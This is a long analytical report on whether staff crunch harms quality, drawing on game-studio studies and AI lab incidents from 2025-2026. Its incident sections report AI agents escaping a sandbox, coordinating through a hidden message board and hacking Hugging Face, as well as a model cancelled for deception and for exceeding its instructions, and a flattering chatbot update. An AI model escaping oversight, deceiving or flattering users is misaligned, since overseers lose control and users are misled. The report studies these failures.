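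Safety staff who change employers can reuse their general skills much more easily than their knowledge of a particular company's mistakes. A good red-teamer can use the same techniques anywhere. But her new employer has little use for the knowledge that one of her old employer's scripts counts crashed runs as passes, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid her to mention it. The old employer still has the script and may have nobody left who remembers the fault. The wider field gains only if people who leave continue in safety work, and those worn out by one safety job may not want another.

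## Crunch in the video game industry and the quality of launches

Video game studios were losing experienced people to long hours well before today's AI labs existed, and their work is similar in other ways. Big games are large software projects, and publishers often announce launch dates a year ahead. Many developers love their work, and *Untangling the Spaghetti Code in Game Development* (2026) links this motivation to more crunch and to a focus on the final product instead of the process. Games are also easier to study, because review scores, patches and refunds are public, while AI labs don't disclose most of their defects.

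Game developers have argued openly about crunch since 2004, when Erin Hoffman anonymously published an article about a studio owned by Electronic Arts. She alleged that the studio required employees to work an average of 85 hours a week without extra pay. The article indirectly led to a $14.9 million settlement for the company's programmers, according to Take This (2016), a mental health charity for the games industry.

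Crunch remained common after that. Byron's *Crunch* (2016) reports that 62% of respondents to a 2015 survey by the International Game Developers Association said their job involved crunch. GamesMarket reports that in a later survey by the association, 63% of the employees who had crunched had done so more than twice in two years, up from 58% in 2021. In a survey described in PC Gamer's *Nearly half of game devs work more than 40 hours per week* (2021), 73% of those who worked more than 40 hours named pressure from themselves as a major reason, and only 14% named management. Staff at AI labs give similar reasons. But a developer who puts pressure on herself to finish a feature before launch is still responding to a deadline that someone else set.

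### A survey of 273 developers

The Game Outcomes Project is the best-known attempt to link crunch to results. In late 2014, Tozour, Wegbreit and colleagues (2014) asked developers roughly 120 questions about the last game they had worked on. They recruited mainly through the association's mailing list, a news site and industry forums. Of the 771 people who responded, 302 finished the survey, and 273 of those described a game that had not been cancelled or abandoned. The researchers scored each game out of 100, giving equal weight to delays, profit, reviews and the team's satisfaction.

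Games made with more overtime tended to score lower. Tozour, Wegbreit and colleagues (2015) report that scores had a correlation of −0.24 with developers saying they had worked a lot of overtime, and −0.47 with developers saying their team seemed stuck in never-ending crunch. Squaring these figures suggests that overtime accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in scores, and never-ending crunch for roughly 22%.

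| Developers' answers | Games scoring above 80 | Games scoring below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Little overtime | 17% | 10% |
| A lot of overtime | 13% | 32% |
| Not stuck in never-ending crunch | 23% | 9% |
| Stuck in never-ending crunch | 4% | 41% |

Games made with a lot of overtime were almost as likely to be hits as games made with little, but about three times as likely to be failures. Outcomes were much worse for teams that never stopped crunching.

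Results were better when developers worked overtime only by choice, but this may be of limited reassurance for AI labs. Even then, games with little overtime tended to do better than games with a lot, and people may be more inclined to remember their overtime as voluntary if the game was a success.

Each respondent rated both the hours and the outcome of their own project, and Tozour and colleagues accept that feelings about a project probably biased some answers. But the relationship between hours and outcome also held for reviews alone, which are harder to misremember. About 10% of respondents named their game, and their answers about its reviews matched the published scores.

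### Post-mortems and patches

Studios often publish a post-mortem after a launch, in which a manager or senior developer describes what went right and wrong. For *Crunch Time*, Edholm, Lidström and colleagues read 78 of these and interviewed five people at four European studios. Crunch came up in 35 of the post-mortems, and its reported effects depended on how long it lasted.

Continuous crunch, which lasted for most of a project, had the worst effects. Teams took shortcuts that led to more bugs, and tired developers created new bugs while fixing old ones. A final crunch in the last few weeks had mixed results. Some games gained features or ran more smoothly, others got worse, and two still came out late. Mini crunches of up to two weeks had only good effects on the product and the schedule, but they left staff stressed and frustrated.

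Only six games had mini crunches, and a studio that can catch up in two weeks was probably not far behind. The hours may also have been quite modest. *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* (2021) reports that Blue Fang Games, which made one of the six games, had earlier described planning its crunch weeks in advance and keeping them to about 48 hours. That is about half as long as the longest weeks reported at OpenAI and Anthropic. Edholm and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting crunch to two weeks at a time, but their findings don't show that two 90-hour weeks in a row are safe.

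Larger collections of post-mortems are less informative about crunch than their size suggests. *Game Industry Problems* (Politowski, Petrillo and colleagues, 2020) sorted 927 problems from 200 post-mortems written between 1997 and 2019. Mentions of crunch declined after 2015, and there were none in 2018 or 2019. But Red Dead Redemption 2, whose crunch was among the most notorious in the industry, came out in 2018, so the lack of mentions reflects what studios chose to publish more than how much they crunched. According to *A holistic look at requirements engineering practices in the gaming industry* (2018), an earlier study of 20 post-mortems by Petrillo and colleagues found crunch to be less of a problem than other writing had suggested. Nearly all such post-mortems are about released games, and most of the games in the larger collection made a profit.

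*What Makes a Game High-rated?* (2021), however, examined 200 game projects and found that the higher-rated games had more crunch but fewer problems with scope, delays and budgets. This may be because ambitious, well-funded studios both crunch more and make better games. The paper warns that it may have too little data and that review scores are a crude measure of success.

Patches seem a more objective measure of a rushed launch, but their number partly reflects a studio's habits. *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examined 50 popular games for urgent updates, defined as those that came out on the same day as another update, came out sooner than the game's usual schedule or were described as hotfixes. Four-fifths of the games had at least one. Frequently updated games had a larger share of same-day updates, and a studio that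 ignored its bugs would look better on this measure than one that fixed them quickly.

Few developers in one survey blamed the schedule for their difficulties with bugs. *We'll Fix It in Post* (Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed, 2021) classified 12,122 bug fixes in 30 games and surveyed 47 developers. Of the 22 who described the main difficulties in finding and fixing bugs, eight mentioned testing and only two mentioned schedules. One developer said that whether bugs came back depended on whether managers allowed time for testing, so these answers may overlap. Neither study of patches measured working hours, so neither can show whether crunch caused the bugs.

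### Cyberpunk 2077

Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game by the Polish studio CD Projekt Red, had the most famous bad launch to follow a crunch. In 2019 the studio's leaders promised that crunch would not be compulsory, and they set a release date of 16 April 2020. They later moved the date to 17 September and then to 19 November. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the studio's head had ordered staff to work six days a week until the launch, and that some had already been working nights and weekends for more than a year. The studio paid for the overtime, as Polish law requires. In October it postponed the game again, to 10 December, which extended the six-day weeks by three weeks.

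About eight million people had pre-ordered the game. Reviewers had received only the PC version, which scored about 86 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic. On the older PlayStation 4 and Xbox One consoles, the game crashed often and ran so badly that many players found it nearly unplayable. The PlayStation 4 version scored about 57. CD Projekt apologised and offered refunds. A week after the launch, Sony removed the game from the PlayStation Store and did not restore it until June 2021.

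Marcin Iwiński, a co-founder, said in January 2021 that the company had designed the game for PCs and underestimated how hard it would be to adapt it to the old consoles. He said that the pandemic had made communication harder and that testing had not revealed many of the problems players met. He took responsibility on behalf of management and asked people not to blame the developers. But developers told Bloomberg that they had found many of these problems and lacked the time to fix them. The company's chief executive had already told investors that management ignored signs that the console versions needed more time.

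Console makers normally test a game before they allow it on sale, but this outside check failed as well. A CD Projekt executive told investors he could only assume the console makers had trusted the studio to fix the problems by launch. An evaluator at an AI lab could make the same mistake by approving a model because someone has promised to add a safeguard.

Fatigue does not explain the worst of the failure well. The same tired developers made the PC version, which had plenty of bugs but was far better received. Well-rested developers would still have struggled to get the game working on seven-year-old consoles by December. Crunch probably did more harm by making the release date look achievable than by tiring the developers. If managers had assumed a 40-hour week from the start, they would have had to choose earlier between delaying the launch and dropping the old consoles.

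Repairing Cyberpunk 2077 took almost three years. CD Projekt released major updates in February 2022 and September 2023, and by then most critics and players considered the game excellent. It had sold more than 30 million copies by late 2024.

### Acclaimed games and Grand Theft Auto VI

Critics praised other games made under heavy crunch. Before Rockstar Games released Red Dead Redemption 2 in October 2018, the company's co-founder Dan Houser mentioned working 100-hour weeks. He later said he had meant only a few senior writers, for about three weeks, but dozens of employees told the news site Kotaku that night and weekend work was routine. The game scored 97 on Metacritic. The Last of Us Part II, which Naughty Dog released in June 2020 after similar reports, scored 93.

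These two games are good evidence that crunch does not always ruin a launch, but weaker evidence that it made the games good, because both studios also had large budgets, years of development time and very talented staff. Scores at launch also leave out some of the harm. The PC version of Red Dead Redemption 2 crashed for many players when it came out a year later. Kotaku reported that by early 2020, 14 of the 20 non-lead designers credited on Naughty Dog's Uncharted 4 (2016) had left the studio.

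A studio can also draw the wrong lesson from past success. BioWare, another maker of role-playing games, worked chaotically for years, and its staff spoke of the "BioWare magic" that would eventually turn the chaos into a wonderful game. Its managers could point to a series of successes, as NASA's could before Challenger. Gamepressure's *Spiral of Crunch* attributes much of the magic to employees' overtime and notes that the magic eventually ran out.

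Jennifer Kolbe, Rockstar's head of publishing, said in October 2026 that the studio had made a conscious effort to move away from crunch for Grand Theft Auto VI, according to GamingBolt's *Red Dead Redemption 2’s Crunch Made GTA 6 Studio Say “We’re Not...”*. Rockstar postponed the game twice, from autumn 2025 to May 2026 and then to 19 November 2026, when it came out. KBY Technologies' *How Grand Theft Auto VI Was Made* reports that the studio had nearly doubled in size by then.

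But some Rockstar employees complained in July about crunch, unclear bonuses and unequal pay, according to PC Games' *Während GTA 6 näher rückt, melden sich Rockstar-Entwickler mit schweren Vorwürfen* (2026). GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar devs allege crunch is so common at the GTA 6 studio* reports that developers also alleged their contracts included crunch unless they opted out. Joking Joystick's *Did Rockstar Avoid Crunch on GTA VI?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the studio appears to have relied less on sustained overtime but has not shown that it avoided crunch.

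The game's publisher estimates that players spent $3.79 billion on it on the first day. This is little evidence of the game's quality, since most buyers had not yet played it. The sales do suggest, however, that a year of delays did not put buyers off, although few companies have a product that people will wait so long for.

### Whether trouble causes crunch

A team that has fallen behind is more likely both to work overtime and to release a bad game, so the two could be correlated even if overtime does no harm. Falling behind is common. In one post-mortem that Politowski and colleagues quote, a team planned to make a game with five developers in six months, but it took eight full-time developers, plus part-timers, two years.

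Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 games are in trouble halfway through. Teams crunch on 80% of the troubled games and 20% of the others. Half of the troubled games fail, as do 10% of the others, and crunch has no effect on either group. A survey would still find that 39% of the games with crunch failed, compared with 16% of those without it, which would make crunch look very harmful.

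Crunch could even reduce failures and look harmful in this comparison. If crunch cut the failure rate among troubled games from 50% to 40%, games with crunch would still fail 32% of the time, twice as often as games without it.

To try to rule this out, Tozour and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each game's score from the answers about planning, staff turnover and everything else except crunch. If crunch rescued troubled games, those with more of it should have done better than predicted. Those games did very slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that crunch can't help a troubled project recover.

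This conclusion is too strong. A model with so many questions and only 273 responses can pick up patterns that are due to chance. One such model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the scores, but this fell to 0.51 on responses not used to fit it, though Tozour and colleagues report that a more constrained version generalized better. Some of the answers may also describe effects of crunch. If long hours made people quit and the game suffered as a result, the harm would appear in the model as an effect of turnover. At most, the test shows that overtime adds little to a prediction once the project's other problems are known.

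The raw correlation between crunch and poor launches probably overstates the harm that crunch does to games, but nobody can say by how much. A better study would take projects that were equally far behind six months before their planned launch, judged by unfinished features and known bugs, and compare those that crunched with those that postponed the launch or cut features. It would measure crashes and refunds in the first month, and would include games that publishers later cancelled. The most useful evidence would come from schedule changes that had nothing to do with the state of the game. For example, if a publisher brings a launch forward by two months to avoid a rival's, the team loses time even though its work was going well.

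A studio could use its own records to compare the bugs that the same developers introduced in crunch weeks and ordinary weeks, on similar code. Byron suggests that teams track how many hours each unit of work takes, but his formula subtracts the share of time spent fixing bugs, which makes a team with more bugs appear to need fewer hours. A better measure would add the hours spent fixing a bug to the task that introduced it.

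### What carries over to AI models

The evidence about planning applies best to AI labs, which also announce dates, add features late and rely on enthusiastic staff to finish on time. Overtime can hide an unrealistic schedule from their managers, as it did at CD Projekt. The evidence about quality applies less well, because critics score a game on what they see and enjoy, and a team that crunches can concentrate on those things. A chatbot could likewise please its first reviewers while a defect in its safeguards went unnoticed, so the acclaim for Red Dead Redemption 2 is little evidence that crunch is safe at AI labs.

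CD Projekt could also repair its game, and the players who bought it early lost only some money and time. An AI company can update a model on its own servers even faster than a studio can patch a game, but the update can't take back instructions the model has already given to someone planning an attack. The company also can't recall the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, if thieves copy them.

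Some game studios avoid crunch by releasing small updates often and setting no hard deadlines. The co-founder of one such studio told Byron that this also makes any single release less likely to have a major problem. AI labs could copy the flexible deadlines more easily than the frequent releases. Each new model needs its own safety tests, so releasing twice as often would give a lab's evaluators up to twice as many models to test.

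## AI incidents in which speed or staff pressure was reported

Evidence from game studios and the space shuttle program can only suggest what might go wrong at an AI lab. AI labs have had several public failures since 2025, and staff or reporters have blamed some of them on haste. Judging whether crunch contributed requires knowing what failed, what pressure staff faced, whether they were tired, and what else could explain the failure.

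| Incident | What failed | Pressure on record | Fatigue on record | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Staff saw warning signs and let the work continue | Executives reportedly wanted fast tests so that models could ship on time | None | OpenAI underestimated its models |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Good metrics outweighed testers' doubts | None specific to this update | None | The metrics rewarded flattery |
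| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 (xAI) | Someone changed Grok's instructions without review | None | None, but the change came at 3:15 a.m. | Someone did it on purpose |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 (xAI) | A code change brought back old instructions | A major launch two days later | None | xAI wanted a less inhibited chatbot |
| Grok 4 launch, July 2025 (xAI) | xAI published no safety report | None stated | None | Earlier versions had no report either |
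| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 (xAI) | Grok undressed real people in photos on request | None | None | xAI chose weak restrictions |

### OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before that.

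OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the work continued. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared server. Staff found signs that an intruder had taken control of the server, took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

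The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it and the information had been inside the company for six weeks. Warnings failed to reach decision-makers in much the same way before the Challenger launch.

OpenAI accepts part of the blame. It says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". OpenAI also admits weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings in that post.

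The decision of 27 June has a simpler explanation than fatigue. The evaluation asked models to hack, so an alert about hacking could easily look like the test working as intended. Staff may also have got used to odd behaviour in the research network, which would be a case of normalization of deviance. The responders understood what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. Either fatigue or overconfidence can cause that kind of mistake.

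27 June was a Saturday, and the next alert came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. Whoever was on call may have been short of colleagues or sleep, but the dates alone don't establish either.

There is much better evidence of deadline pressure. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, the employees said that the company added no further safeguards.

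If the employees' account is right, executives put a launch schedule ahead of a specific safety concern, which is close to the first step in the causal chain from crunch to harm. The concern was also well founded. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning and used them on many training runs, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

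This still doesn't show that the deadline caused the break-in. It isn't clear which tests the two employees meant, or whether the safeguards they wanted would have covered this evaluation. Paging the security team also helps only if the person paged stops the run, and on 27 June the on-call staff received an alert and let the run continue.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to 杨, he also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. These general assurances don't settle what the executives told the two employees.

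The release date of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that staff restarted the tests in a rush to finish before the launch. Fortune (2026) gives the date as 9 July, two days after the tests resumed, and one version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in. But a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and neither OpenAI nor Fortune links the restart to the launch.

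Complaints about priorities at OpenAI also predate any recent sprint. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. After talking with leaders and the board, some believed that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. This suggests years of competitive pressure, which a few quiet weeks between launches would not remove.

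Several other explanations do not depend on deadlines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. In a letter to Altman, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) blamed improper sandboxing and flawed security practices. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued in an essay that the company's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

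Brockman's explanation seems to me the wrong thing to set against haste, because the two work together.

 

Someone who believes a model can't escape will see extra monitoring just before a launch as a waste of time. A well-rested person on call who believed this would probably have let the run continue too.

Incidents at other companies also suggest that models became more capable than their testers expected. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But these companies are competing with OpenAI and each other, so haste may also have contributed to their incidents.

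Outside reviewers can say little about the staff decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the sighting in late May and the on-call decision in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response processes separately.

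### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI overruled its own testers and released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot excessively flattering, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. In examples that users posted, it praised absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later.

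In a post-mortem the following week, OpenAI wrote that its standard test results had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial measured the wrong thing, so more sleep or a longer trial might not have changed that decision. In an invented example where 55% of people prefer the more flattering version, its lead over an even split is about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) in a trial of 1,000 people and about 32 times in a trial of 100,000. A larger trial would therefore make managers more confident in launching the more flattering version.

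A test for sycophancy would have been more useful, but OpenAI had none among its launch checks, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Haste may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's testing windows had reportedly become short by then. But in its account of this update, OpenAI described managers who gave too little weight to a warning, and did not mention a deadline or tired staff.

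Long hours may even have helped OpenAI fix the problem, since staff changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI also promised to let testers' doubts block future launches even when the metrics look good, a remedy that fits the failure better than shorter hours would.

### Haste and policy at xAI

xAI is unusually open about its hardcore culture, so its failures are an obvious place to look for the effects of overwork. Most of them look more like the results of deliberate choices.

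On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the company's review process. Whoever made the change probably meant it, because they instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. That is unlike the slips tired people tend to make, although the hour fits the reports of all-night work and is close to the low point of the body clock.

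Overwork is a more plausible explanation for the weak controls. In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said the employee made the change without asking anyone. Three months later, one person could evidently still change the instructions without anyone else's approval. A company in a hurry can easily put off fixing that, but a company that trusts its engineers too much could do the same without any time pressure.

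After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change late on 7 July, which had made Grok follow outdated instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremist posts when it replied to them.

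By this account, the code change was an accident, and reviewers in less of a hurry might have caught it. But xAI wrote the instructions themselves deliberately. Musk had complained for months that chatbots were too politically correct, and xAI had recently published instructions for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. A rested team carrying out the same policy would have run much the same risk. The 16 hours that the change stayed live are harder to excuse, because the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring only two months earlier.

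xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. It published no system card, the safety report that other leading labs usually release with a major model. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

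Some of the faults that appeared after Grok 4's launch should have been easy to find, and testers with a few more days might have asked the simple questions that exposed them. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found the MechaHitler jokes and repeated them. It also sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI fixed both faults by adjusting the model's instructions.

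The missing report is weaker evidence of haste. According to Nolan, xAI had not published safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either, despite signing an international commitment in 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, so it evidently didn't think it needed to delay the launch for one. Google and OpenAI have also released models before publishing their safety reports.

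The scandal over Grok's sexualised images was even more a result of policy. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photos of real people, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, and several days later it announced a broader block on such edits of real people.

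A rushed launch might explain why the feature lacked a filter on the first day, but not why xAI kept it running for so long, since switching off a feature takes far less work than building one. xAI had also sold a "spicy" mode for its image generator since the previous summer, and CNN reported that shortly before the scandal Musk told staff he was unhappy with the generator's restrictions. This fits former employees' complaint that xAI neglected safety, a problem that shorter hours would have done little to fix.

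Haste and policy can have the same cause. An owner who sees filters as censorship and sets 24-hour deadlines will tend to get products with few filters and little testing. But the distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a limit on working hours can't protect the public from a feature that managers want to release.

### Launches and training runs that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI repeatedly delayed its plans over safety concerns in the late summer of 2026. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no such written rule to cite. A rule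 like this makes a tester's job easier because she only has to show that the model may have crossed a risk threshold, and doesn't have to persuade her managers that a delay is worthwhile.

Later in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. A pause relieves time pressure but doesn't necessarily reduce workloads. OpenAI described the security work as a substantial engineering effort, so some of its security engineers may have worked harder during the pause than before it.

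OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Altman said the model had taken "some extra time" to meet the safety and alignment standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Even a few extra weeks is a lot for evaluators who are used to having days.

OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before 29 September, apparently during the pause.

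The clearest case of a test stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. OpenAI scrapped the release. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

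This is good evidence that test results can outweigh pressure to release at a lab, since Gangwar describes OpenAI's pace that month as "breakneck". But circumstances made it unusually easy for OpenAI to heed the tests. It had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. It was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and another public failure would have been very damaging.

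The cancelled launch also provides little evidence about problems that nobody tests for, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI already had and took seriously. In the Hugging Face case the monitors were not running, and in the GPT-4o case the company had no test for flattery. A lab can respond well to every bad result it sees and still miss problems because its staff never had time to build the checks that would catch them.

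### Missing records of hours and staffing

No AI company appears to have published an incident report that records how long the people involved had been working. OpenAI's 37-page technical report has sections on security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but none on working hours or staffing. xAI gave the time of the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions, but not how long the person responsible had been working.

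Space shuttle investigators established how long the operators who mistakenly drained the liquid oxygen had been on shift. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable information about the staff who were on call on 27 June 2026.

Without such records, nobody can conclude that fatigue contributed to any of these failures or rule it out, so defenders of long hours can't cite the lack of any mention of fatigue in the reports as evidence for their view. Nobody can tell whether a reviewer was tired or overloaded, or compare labs, either. OpenAI has disclosed more cases of misbehaving agents than its rivals, according to 杨, but without figures for hours at each company, this could reflect harder work, more capable models or greater openness.

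Incident records alone would not be enough to show whether sprints raise the risk of incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff spend 40% of their weeks in a sprint. Of every 12 incidents, about 5 would happen during a sprint if sprints made no difference, and about 7 if sprints doubled the risk. Chance could easily produce either number, and it would take at least 50 incidents to tell the two possibilities apart reliably.

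Alerts are much more common than incidents, so a lab could learn faster from them. For each alert, it could record how long the person on call had been awake, how many other alerts had come in that shift, and whether the decision turned out to be right. Outsiders may get some of this information through subpoenas. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. It would be sensible to ask for the duty roster for 27 June.

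## Whether mission-driven intensity is compatible with careful safety work

Some people who work on AI safety would accept a few more mistakes from tired staff if long hours also got more safety work done before dangerous AI arrives. This is the best defence of crunch at AI labs because it is based on public safety rather than profit or pride.

### The argument from short timelines

The argument goes roughly like this:

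1. AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years.
2. Safety work done before then counts for far more than safety work done afterwards.
3. People who work longer hours get more safety work done.
4. So safety staff should work very hard now, even if they couldn't keep it up for a whole career.

People seldom set out all four steps, but many accept some of them. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, models that can complete 12-hour tasks would be followed a year later by models that can complete 96-hour tasks. Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. *Advice to a new EA org employee* warns a recruit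 that an ambitious organisation whose staff expect powerful AI soon "is not trying to guard you against burnout".

Defenders of long hours can also argue that some people may be good enough for a safety job only if they work 60 hours a week. With sustainable hours, these people might not contribute at all. But an evaluator who burns out in 2026 will be missing in 2028, when the models she knows how to test may be much more dangerous.

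The competitive version of the argument holds that a careful lab must keep up with its rivals, because a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how the industry behaves. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this argument to defend the company's weaker commitments on pausing. He said that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would not have "any real credibility to talk about risks", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

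A careful lab can apparently accept some delay and remain competitive. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Anthropic said it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic was still one of the leading labs that November.

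A bigger problem is that long hours can make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If it is 24 months away and everyone at every lab starts working 20% faster, it will arrive in 20 months. Safety teams will do 24 months' worth of work in that time, as much as they would have done anyway, but they will have four months less for anything that effort can't speed up, such as getting a law passed. Long hours increase the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives only if safety teams speed up more than the people who build the models.

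The competitive version requires the whole company to hurry, so the problem is worst there. A lab can reply that its rivals will set the pace whatever it does. This reply is reasonable from a company well behind the frontier, but weaker from one that the others are trying to catch.

### What longer weeks produce

The claim that longer hours produce more work is easier to test. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analyses records that British investigators collected at munitions factories during the First World War. Its main data are 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, most of them women, at a factory in the Midlands. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week.

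Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that it rose more and more slowly and reached its maximum at about 63 hours. Output at 70 hours was about the same as at 56, so the extra 14 hours added almost nothing.

This partly supports Sergey Brin's advice to Google's AI staff, since total output peaked near 60 hours a week, but output per hour peaked at 49. Pencavel's data contain no 90-hour weeks, but nothing in the curve suggests that they would have increased output.

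For the same weekly hours, output was also about 10% lower when people worked on Sunday instead of taking the day off. Pencavel estimates that seven ten-hour days produced slightly less than six eight-hour days. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) argues that a long week also harms later work if it leaves people too little time to recover.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Relatively few of the observations come from weeks above 63 hours, and Pencavel suggests the more cautious conclusion that output changes little as hours rise above 60. The hours were also not randomly assigned. The records leave out workers who were too ill to come in, which probably makes long hours look less tiring than they were.

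A modern study of a call centre found no threshold. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* reports that agents who worked 1% longer in a day handled about 0.9% more calls. In the munitions factory's longer weeks, 1% more hours went with about 0.17% more output. The two results may not conflict, because most of the call centre's staff worked part-time, well under 49 hours a week. For someone who goes from 50 hours to 60, the munitions figure implies about 3% more output and the call-centre figure about 18%.

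### Volume and insight

Safety research depends more on insight than factory work does. One good idea about how to detect deception in a model could be worth more than a year of routine experiments, and nobody can produce one on demand by working late. Long hours may still help a researcher who has a complicated experiment clear in her mind, because she may get further in one 12-hour day than in two 6-hour days. Much safety work also requires little insight, and a team that needs 200 test tasks will build more of them in 50 hours than in 35.

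Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, compares AI research with athletics in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He writes that people who love their work can put in very long hours without feeling that it is work, but that without rest, mental sharpness can decline faster than physical performance. In his experience, working too hard leads to narrower and less creative approaches.

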